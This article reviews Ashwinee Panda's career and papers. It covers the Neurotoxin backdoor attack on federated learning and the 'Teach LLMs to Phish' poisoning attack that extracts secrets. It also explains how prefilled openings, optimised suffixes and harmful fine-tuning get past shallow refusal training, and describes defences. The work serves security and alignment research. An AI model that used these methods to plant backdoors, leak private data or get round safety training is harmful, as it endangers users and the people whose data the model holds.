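# Ashwinee Panda: education, research and career

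## Berkeley, a start-up and work on federated learning, 2016 to 2022

Ashwinee Panda is a machine-learning researcher whose papers cover attacks on AI models, the privacy of their training data and the methods used to train them. He studied at UC Berkeley, took his PhD at Princeton under Prateek Mittal and then became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland. His profile at TRAILS, a Maryland institute for trustworthy AI, confirms the fellowship. According to his latest CV, he now works on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired outputs) at the company Together AI.

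The evidence for Panda's early career comes mostly from his own website and CVs. He was at Berkeley from 2016 to 2020, where Joseph Gonzalez advised him, and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer sciences. He also helped teach Berkeley's courses on discrete mathematics and on machine learning. SoftPBT, an early research project with Gonzalez, was a method for finding good training settings efficiently. Panda's 2024 CV lists it as a 2019 submission to the NeurIPS conference, but his website gives no venue.

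While at Berkeley, Panda founded DiscreetAI, which he describes on his website as a venture-backed start-up selling privacy-preserving machine learning as a service. He writes that it built systems for Fortune 500 companies and is now inactive. His 2024 CV lists him as its chief executive from 2018 to 2022, so the job overlapped with the first two years of his doctorate. His latest CV omits the company from his work history.

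Panda's May 2025 CV lists two prizes from 2018, the grand prize of Berkeley's LAUNCH programme and first prize at a Y Combinator hackathon. His website calls the hackathon the first that Y Combinator held. *Haas MBAs & Founders Hope To Excite Investors* (Poets&Quants, 2017) describes LAUNCH as a three-month accelerator at Berkeley's Haas business school for start-ups with a founder from the University of California, and puts that year's grand prize at $25,000. This report relies on Panda's own account for both wins.

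In 2020 he moved to Mittal's group at Princeton with the university's Gordon Wu Fellowship, which his CVs also list. His CV and the affiliation on his 2022 paper give his field as electrical and computer engineering. They are better evidence than *Ashwinee Panda*, a profile on the org-chart site The Org, which lists his doctorate as computer science.

### A round of federated learning

The start-up's product and Panda's first three conference papers are all based on federated learning, which trains one shared model on many users' devices. The devices send model updates to a server and keep the users' data. Google uses federated learning to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, and Apple uses it to personalise Siri.

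A round begins when the server picks some of the devices and sends each the current model. Each device trains its copy on its own data, then subtracts the old weights (the numbers that make up the model) from the new ones. The difference is the device's update, with one number, or coordinate, for each weight. The devices upload their updates, and the server averages them, usually counting devices with more data more heavily. The server then adds the average to the shared model and makes a new selection of devices for the next round.

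The server never sees the data, which is good for privacy and bad for security. Poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data or with the updates it learns from. In ordinary training a poisoner can usually reach only the data. In federated learning, as Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, explain, whoever controls a device also controls how it trains and what it uploads. One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. A keyboard model might behave normally until someone types the name of a certain company, and then suggest a slander. (Panda later turned poisoning to another end, extracting private data from language models.)

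### Sending and applying only the largest changes

His first paper at a major conference was *FetchSGD* (2020), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with Panda and Daniel Rothchild as joint first authors. It is about bandwidth and does not consider attackers. A model with millions of weights produces updates with millions of numbers, and phones are slow to upload them.

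An obvious economy is to keep only the k largest coordinates of an update, whether positive or negative, and drop the rest. This is top-k sparsification. Dropping the rest for good harms training, so the usual remedy is to remember the leftovers and add them to the next update. Suppose a model has five weights and k is 2:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: average update | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
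| Applied to the model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Left over | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Round 2: average update | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Update plus leftovers | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Applied to the model | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |

Because the leftovers are included, round 2 changes coordinates 3 and 5, where the signals are small but steady, instead of changing coordinates 1 and 4 again.

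A phone may take part in training only once, in which case any leftovers stored on it are never used. FetchSGD stores them on the server instead. Each device compresses its whole update with a Count Sketch, which projects a long vector at random into a much smaller one, from which the largest entries can still be recovered approximately. Count Sketches are linear, meaning that the sum of two sketches is the sketch of the sum, so the server can add up the sketches it receives, add the sketched leftovers from earlier rounds, and only then extract the k largest entries.

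FetchSGD works only if a few coordinates of the updates stand out. The paper proves that if at least one coordinate carries a fixed share of the accumulated update's squared size at every step, FetchSGD converges at the same rate as uncompressed training, with an error term that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. A milder assumption, that large coordinates emerge when several consecutive updates are summed, yields a slower rate of 1/T^(1/3). The experiments do not quite match either proof, because they use networks that are less smooth than the theory requires and a simpler memory than the second proof does.

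The researchers deliberately tested FetchSGD under difficult conditions. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, they simulated 10,000 devices with five pictures each, all from one class. For CIFAR-100, they simulated 50,000 devices with a single picture each. FetchSGD outperformed the rival methods in both cases, and many of the rivals' runs failed to train at all. In the language test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-small, a model with 124 million weights, meaning that they trained the already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The data were conversations split among 17,568 devices by the persona each speaker had to play. The researchers scored the model on how well it predicted the next token, which is a word or part of one. FetchSGD cut the data sent to and from the devices by a factor of 3.9 without hurting that score. On a handwriting dataset with about 200 images per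 device, FetchSGD was competitive, but a version of ordinary top-k did better. FetchSGD has an advantage when each device holds little data and the devices differ a lot.

### Sparsity as a defence

Top-k can also block sabotage as a side effect. In the table above, a saboteur who tries to shift coordinate 2 has no effect in either round, because the change is too small to be selected. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) built a defence on this. It was Panda's first conference paper as sole first author, and it appeared in 2022 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

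The defence first clips every device's update, scaling it down if its overall length exceeds a limit. The server then averages the clipped updates, adds the leftovers and applies only the top k coordinates. An attacker needs large entries to get into the top k, which clipping prevents. The leftovers could still help a patient attacker, since small pushes in the same direction add up. The main tests are relevant to this risk because the attackers in them stay for the whole of training.

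To argue for the design mathematically, the paper uses a certified radius: an upper limit on how far poisoning can move the final model from where clean training would have taken it. For ordinary training the limit is

R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ · ρ

where ρ is the most poison that can enter in one round, d is the number of weights, Λ is the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) over all rounds, and c measures how strongly a shift in the model changes the next update. The power is there because errors compound: a slightly poisoned model produces slightly wrong updates even on honest devices. With sparsification the limit becomes

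R = Λ(1 + wc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ)

where w is 2k (or d, if that is smaller) and γ bounds what top-k leaves out of an update. For the smaller image model in the tests, with about 7 million weights and k at 1,000, w is 2,000, so the number that compounds shrinks by a factor of 3,500. The added 2γ is the price. Panda and colleagues concede that such limits may be loose, and a short distance between two models makes it likely, not certain, that they give the same answers. The formula is a reason to expect the defence to work, and the experiments have to show that it does.

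In the harder setting, 2% of the devices are malicious, honest devices hold very different data, and the attackers collude by sending identical updates. On three of the datasets, the attackers try to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, 1,000 of 35,000 devices try to make the model read the digit 7 as a 1. The table gives the share of these targets on which the attack succeeded.

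| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% |

Trimmed mean and Bulyan try to discard outliers. Colluding attackers defeat Bulyan easily because their updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero and none looks like an outlier.

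SparseFed gave real protection in these tests, but its effect on normal accuracy is less clear than the paper's introduction suggests. Panda and colleagues write there that it lowers accuracy by no more than 1%. In their own comparison without attackers, accuracy fell from 90% to 87% with k at 50,000, and to 79.8% with k at the stricter setting of 1,000, which they report using for every dataset except FEMNIST. Clipping alone lowered accuracy by two points. Basic SparseFed also saves no bandwidth, because devices must send full updates, but replacing exact top-k with FetchSGD's sketches restores the saving.

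### Backdoors that outlast retraining

Backdoors in federated learning tend to fade after the attacker leaves, because honest devices keep training and their updates eventually overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) showed that an attacker can slow this considerably. Zhengming Zhang and Panda were joint first authors, and the other six authors included Gonzalez and Mittal. The paper was in a spotlight session at ICML, and Panda's website lists it as a spotlight, but his CVs list it as an oral.

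Like the two earlier papers, the attack exploits the fact that most of the size of an honest update is in a few coordinates. Most weights therefore barely change from round to round. Neurotoxin confines the backdoor to those weights, where later honest updates are less likely to erase it. It adds to existing attacks, so it cannot help an attacker who fails to plant a backdoor in the first place.

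Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it kept working more than half the time after the attacker left. They ran ten tasks on text and images, all with clipping on. In the main experiment, a small language model learned to predict the next word of Reddit posts held on 8,000 devices. Ten devices took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of them for 40 rounds. An ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 67. The paper describes this as five times as long, but the ratio is about six.

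Other results are more modest. With two more sets of trigger phrases on the same task, backdoors lasted 70 and 54 rounds with Neurotoxin, compared with 17 and 18 without it. On the second of these sets, the gap nearly closed, to 173 rounds against 159, when the attacker stayed for 100 rounds instead of 40. On CIFAR-10, one backdoor lasted 279 rounds against 116. Neurotoxin made little difference on GPT-2, because ordinary backdoors already persisted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large models may be harder to clean in general, but the comparison is loose because the attack on GPT-2 began at round 0 and the one on the small model at round 2,000. They estimate that Neurotoxin makes backdoors last two to five times longer in most cases, so the "up to 5X" on Panda's website is the top of that range.

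Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences. A little random noise added by the server cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13, a proportionally larger drop for Neurotoxin. This is consistent with the explanation of why the attack works, since Neurotoxin relies on weights that are otherwise rarely disturbed. A detector that looked for unusual updates did not keep the backdoor out. SparseFed, which applies only the large coordinates that Neurotoxin avoids, weakened the attack on the Reddit task but did not stop it.

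Later researchers have kept Neurotoxin as a standard test. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that DeepSight, a method for filtering out suspicious updates, reached a detection accuracy of 0.84 to 0.90 against it across five image datasets, which is good but leaves errors in every round. *FedSurrogate* (2026) still counts the attack as a harder case for defences that look for updates of unusual size or direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that such filters also face a practical obstacle, because many deployed systems encrypt individual updates so that the server can read only their sum.

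Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also question how long the backdoor lasts. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for such attacks, they object that Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. If so, the lifespans partly measure how long a model retains particular examples, which is easier than applying the backdoor to new ones. They also found that such attacks vary greatly in strength and durability depending on whether the malicious devices share one dataset, as Neurotoxin's did.

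Lachnit and Karame raise the broader problem that papers on backdoors often choose the honest devices' training settings with little justification, even though these settings can greatly affect how long a backdoor lasts. By tuning settings such as learning rate and batch size on honest devices, they cut the lifespan of one strong recent backdoor by 98.6%, with no other defence and a loss of 2.9 points in normal accuracy. They tested four later attacks and not Neurotoxin itself, but Neurotoxin's backdoor also has to survive honest training, so its lifespan probably depends on those settings too.

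## Privacy research at Princeton, 2022 to 2025

After Neurotoxin, Panda's work at Princeton shifted from the security of models to the privacy of the people whose data is used to train them. Between 2023 and 2025 he published an attack that extracts private data, several training methods that limit such leaks and a better way to measure them. He also worked with Xiangyu Qi on the safety of language models. Mittal is the last author of all the privacy papers, and Panda and Xinyu Tang, also at Princeton, are joint first authors of four of them. In his latest CV, Panda (2026) gives 2024 as the end of his doctorate and does not name a dissertation.

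### Teaching a model to leak

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word, mostly passages that occur many times. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) showed that poisoning can make a model memorise a secret that appears only once or twice in training. Panda was first author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and followed a 2023 workshop paper by Panda, Zhang and colleagues, *Teach GPT To Phish*. Christopher Choquette-Choo, of Google DeepMind, joined for the full version and later worked on the privacy audits.

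The imagined victim is a company that fine-tunes a language model on its own emails, chats and internal documents. The attacker can slip dozens of short texts, at most 100, into the training data. They could do this by posting the texts on a website that a model developer will scrape, or by working at the company. They do not know the secret and have at best a rough idea of the text around it. Later they can prompt the finished model and read its answers, as any user can.

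The attack has three phases. The attacker first plants harmless-looking sentences that end in a made-up number of the kind they want to steal, such as a card number. The model learns from these sentences to memorise numbers in similar contexts. The company then fine-tunes the model on data containing a real person's number, which the model memorises. Finally, the attacker prompts the model with text similar to what preceded the real number, and the model completes the text with that number.

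Panda and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, mostly using a version with 2.8 billion weights that they fine-tuned on Enron emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that normally appeared twice, 100 training steps apart. They ran at least 100 trials per setting, training a new model for each, and counted an extraction only if all 12 digits were right.

With 50 poisons made of random sentences, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. Without poisoning it never did. A small change of wording that kept the model from memorising the poisons' own digits raised the rate to 15%. Success also depended heavily on what the attacker knew. An attacker who knew only that the secret would follow a short biography could reach 40% by using a biography of an unrelated historical figure in the poisons. An attacker who knew the exact text before the secret could succeed two-thirds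 of the time with 25 poisons. Panda and colleagues call this assumption very strong and present it as an upper limit. The abstract gives a top rate of 50%, but the body of the paper reports up to 80%.

Larger models and models with more pretraining (the general training before fine-tuning) leaked more. A second copy of the secret raised the extraction rate by about 20 percentage points. Longer secrets were harder to extract. The attack recovered 21-digit numbers at most 1% of the time if they appeared once, but nearly 20% if they appeared twice. Removing duplicate texts from the training data, a common precaution, does not stop the attack, because the attacker can word each poison differently.

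The poison can also take effect long after the model was trained on it. When the researchers planted poisons a third of the way through pretraining and then trained on clean text for 10,000 steps, they still extracted 30% of secrets. When they planted the poisons at the end of pretraining, they extracted almost 10%. These gaps are much longer than those Neurotoxin's backdoors had survived. However, the experiments on persistence, model size and secret length all made the strong assumption that the attacker knows the text before the secret, so they provide little evidence of how a less informed attacker would do.

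The model retained the secret itself for less time. In the main experiments the attacker could try to extract it at every training step, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. When they made the attacker wait, the success rate fell to zero after 1,000 further steps on clean data. In a test with ten secrets, however, the strongest version of the attack still recovered at least one of them more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps. Whether a real company's model would leak therefore depends partly on how much training follows the sensitive document.

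The study also left defences largely untested. Panda and colleagues discussed filtering out personal details and planting dummy numbers for the attacker to find, but their most general proposal was differential privacy. They thought it impractical at the time because no efficient method could fine-tune a model with billions of weights this way without making it much worse.

### Differential privacy and its costs

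Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one example can raise the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the example makes no difference, at ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at ε = 4 by up to 55. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in 100,000. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0.

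The standard way to train a network under this guarantee is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example in a batch yields a gradient, a list of numbers for how the weights should change to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD changes the weights w as follows:

w′ = w − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ)/C + σξ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the number of examples in the batch and η is the learning rate. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C, as SparseFed did with whole updates from devices, so no single example can change the weights much. The random noise σξ hides the influence that remains. More noise lowers ε but also makes the model less accurate.

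Four of Panda's papers try to reduce the drawbacks of private training. In *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, he and Tang studied how to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. Every trial run on private data leaks a little information, so a long search can use up the privacy allowance before the real training begins. Their method runs trials with very small values of ε, which use little of the allowance, and extrapolates the best settings along a straight line to the final run. According to Panda, it did significantly better than earlier methods on both privacy and the amount of computing needed. Saeed Mahloujifar, a co-author of SparseFed, also worked on this paper. Panda's latest CV lists it under ICML 2025, but his previous CV and the reference list of his auditing paper give 2024.

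Tang and Panda's paper on synthetic images was a spotlight at NeurIPS in 2023. In their method, a network first learns general visual features from images generated by random processes. These images contain nobody's data, so learning from them does not reduce anyone's privacy, and the network has less to learn in the private training that follows. Panda reports strong results on private image tasks but gives no figures on his website. Princeton University also lists a journal version from March 2025.

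Another approach does not change the model's weights. In-context learning means putting worked examples into the prompt, and a model may repeat those examples to users. Tong Wu, Panda and Tianhao Wang were joint first authors of an ICLR 2024 paper on this problem (Wang, 2025). Their method divides the private examples among several prompts and adds noise when it combines the answers, so that no single example decides the outcome. It can produce whole sentences, and it works with models available only through an online service. Panda calls it the first method for differentially private in-context learning, but this claim is open to dispute because his auditing paper also cites a 2023 conference paper by Haonan Duan and colleagues under that heading.

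The fourth paper, on fine-tuning language models, appeared in the journal TMLR in 2025. Its method avoids backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, which needs a lot of memory. Instead, it shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and checks whether the error on the private examples rises or falls. The direction is independent of the data, so the method only has to clip and add noise to one number, which sets the size of the step. Panda describes the method as the first to achieve a useful balance of privacy and quality under pure differential privacy. It targets the obstacle that had made the defence seem impractical in the phishing paper.

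### Better canaries for privacy audits

Differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, but only if the code is correct and the mathematics applies. A privacy audit gives a lower bound by attacking the trained model and measuring what it reveals. If the measured leakage exceeds the limit, there is a mistake. Leakage far below the limit means either that the model is safer than the limit implies or that the attack was weak.

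In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), joint first authors Panda and Tang and their colleagues aimed to strengthen the attack used in privacy audits. Audits of this kind use canaries, which are artificial examples that the auditor creates. Only some canaries go into the training data, and the auditor tries to tell from the model's behaviour which ones it was trained on. The attack in this paper simply guesses that a canary was in the data if the model predicts it well.

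Google had made its canaries for the PaLM 2 and Gemini models from random tokens, and concluded that the models memorised little. Other researchers were meanwhile extracting real training data from commercial models. Panda and colleagues suspected that random tokens are simply hard to memorise, so they kept the simple attack and changed the canaries. Each of theirs was a normal piece of text followed by a single unexpected token. They compared several ways to choose it:

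- the rarest tokens in the dataset (unigram canaries)
- a token that rarely follows the one before it (bigram canaries)
- the token that the model itself considers least likely
- a new token, added to the model's vocabulary, that occurs nowhere else

New tokens work because a model stores a separate row of numbers for each token and updates the row only when the token appears in training, so even a single canary containing the token changes its row. The researchers confirmed this by freezing the rows during a later audit, which found almost nothing.

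The table shows how many of the inserted canaries the attack detected, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the canaries that had not been inserted. All these models were fine-tuned without privacy protection on PersonaChat, a set of conversations.

| Model | Random token | Bigram | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
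| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8% | 25.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

The result highlighted in the abstract is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the improvement is close to the largest. Bigram canaries beat random ones on all ten models. New-token canaries beat random ones on nine but did worse on Llama. A higher learning rate nearly doubled their detection rate on Llama to 54.6%, but predictions on normal text were slightly worse.

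The comparison is also somewhat unfair to earlier audits, because its random canaries had secrets of one token and Google's had secrets of 50. When Panda and colleagues lengthened theirs to eight tokens, detection on GPT-2 small rose from 4.4% to 24.8%. Unigram canaries of the same length still did better, at 38.6%, but on GPT-2 XL the difference was only 59% to 55.6%. The results apply mainly to fine-tuning, because detection fell sharply when the model learned to predict the whole text, as it does in pretraining, rather than only the canary token. Detection with new tokens was then 13.2% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.8% on Llama.

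### From detection rates to epsilon

The definition of differential privacy turns such rates into a value for ε. Let S be the set of results in which the attack labels a certain canary as training data. If the canary was in the data, the probability of S is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and with δ ignored,

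ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR)

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gives ln(0.496/0.01), or about 3.9, with the new tokens and ln(0.042/0.01), or about 1.4, with the random tokens. An auditor using random canaries would have seriously underestimated the model's leakage.

These values are calculated as if the measured rates were exact. With 500 canaries in the data and 500 outside it, a false-positive rate of 1% means five errors, and the true rate could plausibly be 2.3%. If we use the less favourable end of a 95% confidence interval for each rate, the bound falls from 3.9 to about 3.0 for the new tokens and from 1.4 to about 0.1 for the random ones, so the audit with random tokens detects almost no leakage.

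The paper's formal audits use a 2023 method by Thomas Steinke and colleagues that needs only one training run. The auditor creates 1,000 canaries, inserts a random half into the training data and makes 100 guesses about which ones were included. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. Even 100 correct guesses could be partly luck, so the highest possible bound at 99% confidence is 2.99.

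Panda and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4. They used two datasets, PersonaChat and a set of restaurant descriptions called E2E, and trained either all the weights or a small added set (LoRA). Each cell gives the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, then at 99%.

| Training | New token | Bigram | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, LoRA | 1.24 / 1.01 | 0.13 / 0 | 0.13 / 0 |
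| E2E, all weights | 1.04 / 0.86 | 0.13 / 0 | 0.13 / 0 |
| PersonaChat, LoRA | 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.05 / 0 |
| PersonaChat, all weights | 0.84 / 0.66 | 1.29 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0 |

The ε ≈ 1 reported in the abstract is the best of these results, and the new tokens averaged 0.77 at 99% confidence. The paper's text gives new tokens a bound of 1.01 for full training on PersonaChat, but its table lists 0.66 for new tokens and 1.00 for bigrams. Both are still a real improvement on random canaries, which never showed any leakage at 99% confidence. Steinke and colleagues had earlier obtained about 1.3 at 95% confidence for an image classifier, also trained at ε = 4.

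The audits needed favourable conditions. The model was trained on each canary about 100 times, and when it was trained on each one about once, the audit found nothing. Random text before the canary token worked better than real text. The new tokens also made the model slightly worse at predicting normal conversation. The bounds are still valid, because differential privacy has to hold for unusual examples too, but an audit of a typical single pass through the data could easily miss a leak.

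### Was it the first?

On his website, Panda calls this "the first method for doing privacy auditing of LLMs". That is too broad, because Google's tests with random canaries and a 2019 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which the paper cites as the start of this line of work, were already privacy audits in the ordinary sense. In the paper, Panda and his colleagues claim only to be the first to get a meaningful result for language models when the auditor cannot train extra models for comparison, tamper with gradients or watch the training. They distinguish their work from PANORAMIA, a 2024 method that estimates leakage without giving a lower bound on ε.

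*The Last Iterate Advantage* (October 2024) is a closer rival. It reports privacy audits of Google's Gemma 2, fine-tuned on PersonaChat with differential privacy. Its canaries used tokens that were in the model's vocabulary but absent from the dataset, which is very close to Panda's idea of new tokens. It left the design of the best canaries to later research. By then, Panda, Tang and colleagues had presented a version of their paper at an ICML workshop, and Panda had given a talk on it at Google in September. The two projects overlapped, and Panda's claim to originality is stronger for the systematic comparison of canaries than for the new tokens.

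*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), by other researchers, uses bigram canaries based on Panda's. Each canary consists of two tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never side by side. The paper tests these alongside canaries written by a language model.

Canaries must be inserted before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* points out that using them to audit an existing model would therefore require expensive retraining. It instead uses random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model treats the ones from the training data differently. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026)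 also aim to audit models without a separate training run.

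## Shallow safety alignment and the ICLR award, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 Panda also worked on safety alignment, the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. His main collaborators were Xiangyu Qi, another of Mittal's doctoral students, and Peter Henderson, also at Princeton. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), on which Panda was third author, showed that specially altered images can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. That autumn he gave talks on alignment at the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich.

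This work and Panda's privacy research both involve fine-tuning, which the phishing attack had exploited. In 2023 Qi, Mittal, Henderson and others, not including Panda, found that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme offered $10 million for technical research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. In his latest CV, Panda lists a $200,000 grant from the programme in 2024 for research on shallow alignment, with himself as principal investigator. According to the resulting paper, the grant supported both him and Qi.

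*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety alignment is often shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Panda is the second of eight authors, after Qi, and Mittal and Henderson are the last two. Five of the eight were at Princeton and three at Google DeepMind. The group released a first version in June 2024, and ICLR published the final one in 2025.

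### Evidence from the first tokens

Aligned models refuse in very similar ways. When Qi and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, the model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then supplied such openings for the unaligned base versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. The table shows how often the completed answer was harmful. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the rates leave out milder failures.

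| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a response which begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Alignment training can therefore produce refusals merely by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

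To check whether real models take this shortcut, the researchers compared aligned and base models token by token. They used a harmful answer to each request and, at every position, gave both models the request and the answer so far. They then measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σᵥ p(v) · ln[p(v)/q(v)]

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, and p(v) and q(v) are their probabilities under the aligned and base models. If the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 99%, the base model gives it 10%, and both give the rest to one other word, D is about 2.2. If the two models' probabilities are identical, D is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

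The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is a weak form of protection:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can push this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the first token h₁. The second factor may stay close to 1, and then anyone who gets h₁ into the response is likely to get the rest.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on its own answers. Once its answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, it has little chance to learn what to do after it has started to help.

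### One explanation for several weaknesses

Several known attacks work by keeping the model from starting its answer with a refusal. Some services let users write the start of the answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Other attackers add text to the request, optimised to make the model likely to start by agreeing. Sampling repeatedly under varied settings can also work, because an answer may eventually start without a refusal.

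Fine-tuning attacks fit the same explanation. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates and 87.9% after six. The first tokens produced the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there.

Harmless data may do damage in a similar way. Aligned models often open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many training examples go straight to the answer. Training on these examples causes large updates to the first tokens, which Qi and colleagues suspect also disrupt refusals. In a run on dialogue summaries, the harmful rate had already reached 22.1% after ten updates and was 25.5% after more than 600.

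Qi and colleagues acknowledge that others had already noticed that fine-tuning mostly affects the start of an answer, and that some had used this to build attacks. Their contribution was to connect the attacks and test the explanation. In the final version, they also state that shallow alignment does not explain every weakness.

### Training a model to recover

If shallowness causes these weaknesses, deeper alignment should reduce several of them at once. The researchers tested this with training examples built from 256 harmful requests. Each example contained a request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time k was zero, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in four harmless examples for every safety example, using answers the original model wrote.

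The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Attack and test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
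| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement on harmful openings is the least surprising, since the model was trained on openings of up to 100 tokens. The other results are better evidence for the theory because the training did not include those attacks. Predictions deep in the answer also moved further from the base model's, but according to the paper's final version, KL divergence does not measure whether a change is an improvement.

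In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five other benchmarks changed by between −0.4 and +1.3 points.

But Qi and colleagues tried this remedy on only one model, and they had to add it to Meta's existing alignment because Meta had not released its training data. The remedy also gave limited protection against malicious fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the new model still had a harmful rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Qi and colleagues called the new model's durability "better" in the first version of the paper and "slightly better" in the final version. They warn in the conclusion that attackers who know about the defence may find ways around it.

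### Protecting the first tokens

The researchers designed a separate remedy for fine-tuning. It replaces the usual training objective with one that restrains changes to the first tokens:

L(θ) = −E Σₜ (2/βₜ) · ln σ(βₜ · ln qₜ)

qₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize L. E is the average over the training examples, each with a request x and an answer y, and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to yₜ, and π_aligned is the probability that the original aligned model assigns to it, so qₜ measures how much more likely the token has become. σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and βₜ sets the strength of the restraint at position t.

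This multiplies each token's ordinary fine-tuning gradient by 2/(1 + qₜ^βₜ). At the start qₜ is 1, so the factor is 1 and the gradient is unchanged. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is about 0.02 if βₜ is 2, which nearly stops further change, but about 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

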